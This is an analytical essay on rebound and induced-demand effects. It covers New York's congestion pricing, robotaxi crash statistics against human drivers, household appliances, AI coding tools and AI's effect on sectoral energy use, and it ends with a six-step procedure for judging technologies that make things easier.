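A flat toll takes a larger share of a small income. Someone who drives into Manhattan 21 days a month pays $189. The MTA halves the toll for registered low-income drivers after their first ten trips each month, which reduces the total to $139.50. Over a year, that is nearly 4 percent of $44,500, the median household income in the poorest fifth of the region's neighbourhoods. In the richest fifth, where the median is $182,000, the full toll takes about 1.2 percent.

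However, most people who work in the zone arrive by public transport, and they benefit from the revenue. In early results summarised by the Public Policy Institute (2025), the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods also had the largest gains in speed. But faster roads in a poor neighbourhood do not compensate a resident who has to drive to Manhattan for a night shift and enters the zone before the overnight discount begins at 9 p.m.

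Vickrey wrote that there is "no excuse for charges below marginal social cost", because a government can always help poor people more efficiently in other ways. This argument holds only if the government actually gives that help. *CARMA* (2022) proposes that commuters use credits rather than money to enter a fast lane. They cannot trade the credits, so a rich commuter can't buy entry every day. But credits raise no money for buses, and a visitor without any would need another way to enter.

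### Political resistance

Vickrey also observed that people who expect to lose from a change are more vocal than those who expect to gain. New York's experience since he first proposed road pricing for Manhattan in the 1950s supports this. As Cook and colleagues recount, Congress blocked one plan in 1977, the city withdrew another in 1987, and a third failed in the state Assembly in 2008. The state authorised the present toll in 2019, suspended it weeks before its planned start in June 2024, and revived it that November at $9 instead of $15.

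The Trump administration ordered New York to end its congestion pricing. Courts have repeatedly sided with the state, but the federal appeal was still pending in late November 2026 (Meyer and Colon 2026, *MTA Lawyer To Judge*). Two suburban counties separately challenged the toll as discriminatory, and lost in the same appeals court in July (Law360, *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing*). Meanwhile, the federal government announced $100 million in grants that other large cities could use for congestion pricing (Nessen 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*), but later deleted the reference to pricing from its online announcement (Meyer and Colon 2026).

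Holding a trial first, as Stockholm did, seems to be the best answer to this resistance, because residents can judge the result for themselves. But a badly designed trial could rule out the policy for a generation.

### Privacy

Charging for every mile requires some record of where a car has been. Arnott (2005), in *City Tolls*, describes Vickrey's 1959 proposal to fit every car with a transponder that would signal to roadside receivers linked to a central computer. Hong Kong tested a similar system between 1983 and 1985, and public fear of government surveillance helped defeat it.

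Simpler charges need less information. A toll at the edge of a zone requires only a record that the car crossed, and Oregon lets drivers in its voluntary mileage programme choose a device that counts miles without tracking location. A driverless car could also calculate its own charge and send only the total, though the government would need a way to check it. The privacy objection is weaker for robotaxis, because the company already knows where every passenger goes and a regulator could charge for the car's movements without learning who was inside.

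### Charges that are too low or too simple

Keeping a toll simple seems to do less harm than setting it low. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026) compared flat tolls with ideal tolls that change continuously. In its numerical experiments, the flat toll that raised the most money brought in 80 to 90 percent as much as the ideal one, and total travel costs were at most 8 to 25 percent above the minimum. The gap widened where public transport was a poor alternative to driving.

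Flat tolls distort the timing of trips. Vickrey warned that a sudden jump in price would create a small rush just before it, and the MTA's counts show one in New York. Weekday entries have risen only in the hour before the full toll starts at 5 a.m. A price that climbed gradually would avoid this.

A low charge is hard to raise later, because every increase reopens the political argument. New York has tried to avoid this by scheduling increases to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. Driverless cars make regular increases more important, because a toll that once kept traffic moving will deter fewer people as time in a car becomes less unpleasant.

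### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was dust from unsealed roads.

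Driverless cars are still at the early stage, judging by the number of vehicles. Waymo had a little over 3,500 robotaxis in mid-2026, or about one for every 85,000 motor vehicles in the United States. No suburb yet depends on cars that drive home empty, and few people would lose anything from a charge on miles driven with no one in the car. Families would resist the charge much more strongly once they had bought houses on the assumption that such trips were free.

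The other half of the dilemma is weaker than it was for the first cars. Nobody knows how many households will buy driverless cars or how far they will move, but the chauffeur experiments, ride-hailing and a century of road building suggest that people will travel more by car if it becomes cheaper or easier. California's reports also give regulators mileage data that their predecessors never had for private cars. This evidence is enough to justify building a way to charge for road use, even if the right price is uncertain.

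However, driverless cars are already harder to control than the small fleet suggests. Waymo has customers, investors and lobbyists. Cities in California cannot set their own limits on its fleet. A charge set too high could also hold back a service badly needed by people who cannot drive.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, since some will be wrong. Road charges are easier to reverse than roads or suburbs. London extended its charging zone westwards in 2007 and removed the extension less than four years later, after strong local opposition.

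## How should automation be judged against broader social goals?

Whether a city should charge for extra driving depends on what it wants from driverless cars, because the same increase in travel can cancel one benefit and leave most of another. Suppose driverless cars crash 80 percent less often per mile, but people travel 60 percent more miles. Crashes then fall by 68 percent, to 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 times their old number. Now suppose the cars use 20 percent less energy per mile and travel rises by only 30 percent. Total energy use then rises by 4 percent, to 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times its old level.

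### Gains per mile and totals

If the harm per mile falls by a fraction $g$ and miles rise by a fraction $r$, total harm changes by a factor of $(1-g)(1+r)$. The increase in travel that exactly cancels the gain is

$$r^* = \frac{g}{1-g}.$$

| Fall in harm per mile | Increase in travel that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 95% | 1,900% |

A 20 percent reduction in harm per mile is cancelled out if people travel a quarter more, which driverless cars could easily cause, but an 80 percent reduction is cancelled out only if they travel five times as much.

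Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, gives a pessimistic example in which driverless cars are 20 percent safer but total driving rises by 30 percent, so crashes rise by 4 percent. He quotes the engineer Philip Koopman, who says that civilised countries count road deaths per person instead of per mile. Koopman is right about which measure matters, but whether Zipper's example describes a real danger depends on how much safer the cars are.

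Waymo's collisions in California fell both in total and per mile in late 2026. According to Hubbard, the company reported 291 collisions in the second quarter and 201 in the third, a drop of 31 percent, although it drove 18 percent more miles. Collisions per mile therefore fell by about 42 percent. This is only one quarter's change, and the state counts any contact, however minor.

### How often robotaxis crash

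Waymo publishes crash figures for 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 95 percent fewer that killed or seriously injured anyone.

Waymo chose the method, and one of its choices considerably raises the crash rate for human drivers. Because people don't report every injury crash to the police, Waymo assumes that 32 percent are missing from the records and adds them back. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

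Independent researchers get similar results for injuries. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower than that of human drivers.

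The results by city are less reassuring. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles, but by only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4 percent higher. If police-reportable crashes fell by 35 percent per mile and driving rose by 60 percent, as it did in the Sacramento experiment, the total number of these crashes would rise by 4 percent. Waymo's own figures show 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but they cover a later period and a more serious kind of crash. Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous.

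Koopman also points out, as Zipper reports, that about half of Waymo's miles in California are empty, so there are fewer people on board to get hurt. This probably makes the injury figures look somewhat better, but crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82 percent, and they depend less on who is in the car. Empty miles matter more when the comparison is per trip. With 1.92 miles of driving for each mile a passenger rides, a reduction of 82 percent per vehicle mile shrinks to about 65 percent per mile of passenger travel.

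Waymo has also driven mostly on city streets with low speed limits, in places with little snow. Its human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison is reasonable for those streets, but it is weak evidence about fast roads, winter weather or cars that households own and maintain. Other robotaxi companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. A software update can change how every car in a fleet drives, so Koopman would restart the count after each major update.

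Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. When Zipper wrote in January 2026, Waymo had driven about 127 million miles and its cars had been in two fatal crashes, or one per 64 million miles. American drivers average about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo looked worse. By 220 million miles there had still been two fatal crashes, or one per 110 million miles, and Waymo looked better. With two crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 30 million miles to one per 900 million. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

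### Safer than whom?

Waymo compares its cars with all local drivers, including drunk ones. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* (2026) argues that robotaxis should be compared with professional drivers. Gothamist reports that, on that basis, Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire fleet.

That ratio compares three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles with 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion, and the margins of error overlap. An opinion piece in City Journal also points out that the taxi regulator probably uses a much narrower definition of serious injury than the one behind the citywide figures. Of the for-hire fleet's 16 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 15 were fatal, compared with 252 of 3,188 across all New York traffic. City Journal applies the citywide ratio of fatal to serious-injury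 crashes to taxis and concludes that Waymo is about eight times safer. This goes too far the other way, because it assumes that taxi crashes follow the citywide pattern and that police in Waymo's cities classify injuries as New York's do.

Injury crashes of all kinds are common enough to compare. Waymo had 0.71 per million miles, 67 percent fewer than the 2.15 for New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Even if replacing those cars with Waymos took 29 percent more driving, as California's latest figures imply, injury crashes would fall by 57 percent. The exact size of the reduction is doubtful because the comparison is between different cities.

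Whether a driverless car makes a passenger safer depends on how she would otherwise have travelled. Streetsblog NYC published an estimate that driverless cars with 90 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would have about 65 deaths per 100 billion passenger miles, compared with 650 for ordinary cars and 30 for public transport. A passenger who switches from the subway to a robotaxi would therefore roughly double her risk of death. But if everyone travelled the same distance, about 17 people would have to leave public transport for robotaxis to cancel the benefit of one driver doing so.

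Robotaxis can increase traffic while reducing injury crashes. Suppose again that half of robotaxi trips replace car trips, split evenly between Ubers or Lyfts and passengers' own cars. Each mile of these trips adds 1.92 miles of robotaxi driving and removes about two-thirds of a mile of human driving, so total driving grows by about 1.25 miles. At Waymo's published rates, a million miles of such trips would add about 1.3 injury crashes and prevent 2.5. Injury crashes would rise only if fewer than about a quarter of the trips replaced car trips.

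### Six steps

These calculations suggest a procedure for judging any technology that makes something easier:

1. State the goal as a total, such as injuries per year in a city. A rate per mile is a means to it.
2. Measure the gain per use on real streets or in real workplaces.
3. Estimate how much more people will use the technology, and compare that with the increase that would cancel the gain.
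4. Check whether each person's use makes it worse for others.
5. Find out who bears the costs, especially among people who never use it.
6. Ask what would be hard to undo in ten years.

People who skip the first step often talk past each other. For example, Waymo cites crashes per mile and Open Plans cites miles driven, and both can be right because they are measuring different things.

For driverless cars, the first three steps lead to different conclusions depending on the goal. The table assumes that all driving becomes driverless, and that the reductions from Waymo and from Teoh and colleagues also hold for roads and owners outside their data. The energy figure is assumed rather than measured.

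| Total | Change per mile | If driving rises 30% | If driving rises 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes (Waymo) | -82% | -77% | -71% |
| Police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | -68% | -58% | -49% |
| Energy use | -20% | +4% | +28% |
| Traffic | none | +30% | +60% |

Extra travel only slightly reduces the safety gain from driverless cars. It more than cancels the energy gain, though cleaner power could reduce the harm from each unit of energy. It also increases traffic. People who cannot drive benefit directly from the extra trips they can make.

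Crowding, the fourth step, applies mainly to traffic, where a moderate increase causes long delays on roads that are already full. On the fifth step, bus passengers lose time, as they would with any added traffic. Pedestrians would live with more cars, but if Waymo's figures hold up, those cars would injure far fewer of them. The sixth step concerns the distant houses and closed bus routes that would follow if empty trips and long commutes stayed cheap. These would take longer to reverse than a robotaxi company's permit, which a city can change in months if it has the power to.

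So a city has good reason to allow driverless cars if it cares most about reducing injuries, and to charge them for using the roads if it cares most about reducing congestion. Most cities care about both and can adopt both policies.

Zipper would also ask whether something cheaper would work better, such as devices that stop a driver from exceeding the speed limit, narrower lanes or protected cycle tracks. Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying. This is a strong argument against spending public money on driverless cars for safety, or delaying other measures until the cars arrive, but a weaker one against permitting them, because companies pay for the cars and a city can build cycle tracks as well.

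### Household appliances

Cowan (1985) argued in *More Work for Mother* that household appliances had not given women the expected leisure. The machines mainly replaced work that men, children and servants had done, while standards of cleanliness rose. Gas stoves, for example, saved husbands the time they had spent chopping wood, but their wives still had to cook.

Early surveys support her. According to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, American housewives in 1960, 1970 and 1980 worked about as many hours as their mothers and grandmothers had between 1910 and 1930. But the early samples were small, and the surveys differed on whether taking a child to the playground counted as work.

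Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked old time diaries to modern surveys. Her estimates cover cooking, cleaning, shopping, household management and family care (NBER, *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century*, 2008). Women aged 18 to 64 spent about six fewer hours a week on this work in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. Men spent 13 more hours a week on it in 2005 than in 1900. Average time per person across the whole population rose slightly.

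Cowan's claim therefore holds up well until the 1960s, since women's housework had fallen by only six hours a week despite running water, electricity and the washing machine. The claim holds up less well after that, when women's hours fell quickly. But appliances explain only part of that fall, because by then many more women had paid jobs and men were doing more at home.

It is also unclear whether appliances caused standards to rise. Horrell and Humphries (2026) found that housework hours increased substantially between the late eighteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, even though most homes had no new domestic technology. Women worked longer to give their families better food, cleaner homes and better health. If standards were rising anyway, appliances may have prevented a larger increase in work, much as a wider road may limit delays in a growing city.

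The washing machine did a great deal to keep clothes clean, but it freed up much less time than its sellers suggested. Crowding played little part in that shortfall, since one family's laundry does not slow down the neighbours' machine. However, a mother may wash a shirt more often because everyone else's children wear clean ones.

### AI coding tools

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers as they adopted AI tools. They matched each one with a similar developer from a year earlier who had not adopted the tool. Commits (saved bundles of changes to a program) rose by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent.

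The gap is large, though slightly smaller than it looks. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous tools, which cannot release software themselves. Excluding those tools, commits rose by 140 percent, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30 percent for releases.

This is a bottleneck rather than a rebound, in which extra use of the final product consumes the saving. People got much more code, but code is an intermediate product, and most of it went no further. People still have to review it, test it and decide whether to release it, and AI had not sped up those steps as much.

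Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows at 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For a single stage in which code $X$ and human effort $H$ matter equally, output would be

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1 and code then rises by 180 percent, output rises by 24 percent. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are illustrative, and the researchers' model has several stages, but the example shows why writing still more code would achieve little. Similarly, a faster motorway saves little time if every car has to leave it through the same crowded junction.

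Charging for code would address a rebound, but a bottleneck calls for faster review, by more people or better AI. Unlike land in a city centre, the capacity to review code could grow quickly, so these estimates may soon be out of date.

Something closer to crowding may occur after apps are released. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months did not, and a larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may have only so much attention, so that each new app makes the others harder to find. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits may be larger.

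### Energy use where people work with AI

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, studied how AI would change energy use in American offices, factories and freight, excluding the data centres that run it. Their model uses the same break-even formula as above, with $g$ as the energy saved per unit of activity and $r$ as the growth in activity. They estimated that energy use in these sectors would rise by 2.16 quadrillion British thermal units a year if firms adopted AI fully. That is about 6 percent of the sectors' current use, and more than three times what American data centres used in 2023.

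| Sector | Assumed strength of demand response | Change in energy use (quadrillion Btu) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 0.3 to 0.7 | -0.22 |
| Industry | 1.5 to 2.5 | +1.25 |
| Commercial transport and freight | 1.5 to 2.5 | +1.12 |

The reasoning is sensible, since rebound tends to be larger for producers than for people who are already warm enough. But the middle column largely determines the last one. In this model, a sector's energy use rises if the response is stronger than about 0.8, and each range He and colleagues chose lies entirely above or below that threshold. Their finding that energy use rose in industry and transport in over 99 percent of simulations therefore mostly reflects their assumptions, as they acknowledge.

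Nobody has yet measured rebound from AI in these sectors, so the assumptions are borrowed from earlier technologies. One is a long-run rebound of about 32 percent for road transport, which would leave two-thirds of a saving intact. The predicted increase in transport must therefore depend on much higher figures, such as the growth in driving caused by ride-hailing and a projection of up to 60 percent more travel in driverless cars. Those figures are for passenger travel, but the model also applies them to freight trains and ships. Converting the borrowed figures more cautiously halves the total increase, to 1.08.

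The forecast also describes conditions far from today's. By the researchers' measure, commercial buildings account for more than four-fifths of the energy use that AI currently affects, and they are the only sector where the researchers expect a saving. The model is more useful as a guide to what to measure next, which is how much more factories produce and hauliers carry when AI cuts their costs.

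### A gain that lasted

Americans drive about three times as many miles as they did in 1970, yet their cars emit far less carbon monoxide and other common exhaust pollutants in total. The US Environmental Protection Agency describes new cars as roughly 99 percent cleaner than 1970 models. Driving would have to increase a hundredfold to cancel a gain of that size. Once refiners stopped adding lead to petrol for cars, extra driving no longer increased lead pollution.

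Catalytic converters succeeded partly because they cut pollution so much, but also because they gave nobody a reason to drive further. They make a car slightly more expensive and no more pleasant to drive. The extra miles came from other causes, such as rising incomes and new suburbs. The law also required every new car to meet the standard, so the gain did not depend on drivers choosing to pay for cleaner air for other people.

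Fuel is a useful contrast because the vehicles and the growth in driving are the same. Fuel use per mile fell much less than pollution did, and American road traffic burns more fuel in total than in 1970.

Regulators still have to check that cars deliver the promised gains on the road. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to pass laboratory tests while emitting up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. A regulator who relies on a manufacturer's tests of a driverless car could be misled in the same way.

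Driverless cars make travel safer, a benefit like that of the catalytic converter, and more comfortable, a benefit like that of a faster road. Most of the extra miles come from the added comfort. Automatic emergency braking and the speed-limiting devices that Zipper recommends provide some of the safety without the comfort, so they give people much less reason to drive further.

### How far roads are a fair precedent

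Roads are an extreme case. Drivers on a motorway at rush hour share a fixed amount of space, they aren't charged for the delay they cause, and many other people would use any space that opened up. Where all three conditions hold, extra use is likely to consume much of any gain. They hold for driverless cars in a city centre at eight in the morning, but a country road at midnight has plenty of space, so a century of urban road building is a poor guide to what happens there.

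Most of the other cases lack at least one condition. Exhaust controls do not stimulate demand. Washing machines do not compete for shared space, and a family eventually runs out of clothes to wash. An office that uses more AI does not need much more heating. Electricity is shared, but customers pay for what they use, so a power company has the money and the incentive to expand supply. But the price usually leaves out some of the pollution, and someone who pays a flat monthly fee for an AI service pays nothing extra for another request.

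Unlike drivers on a busy road, people who copy software don't slow each other down. In the coding study, the closest match to a jammed road is the time people spend reviewing others' changes. Many volunteer projects let anyone submit a change for free, and AI has made submitting one much easier. A project with a growing backlog has roughly the same choices as a city with a traffic jam. It can recruit more reviewers, limit how many changes each person may submit, or make people wait.
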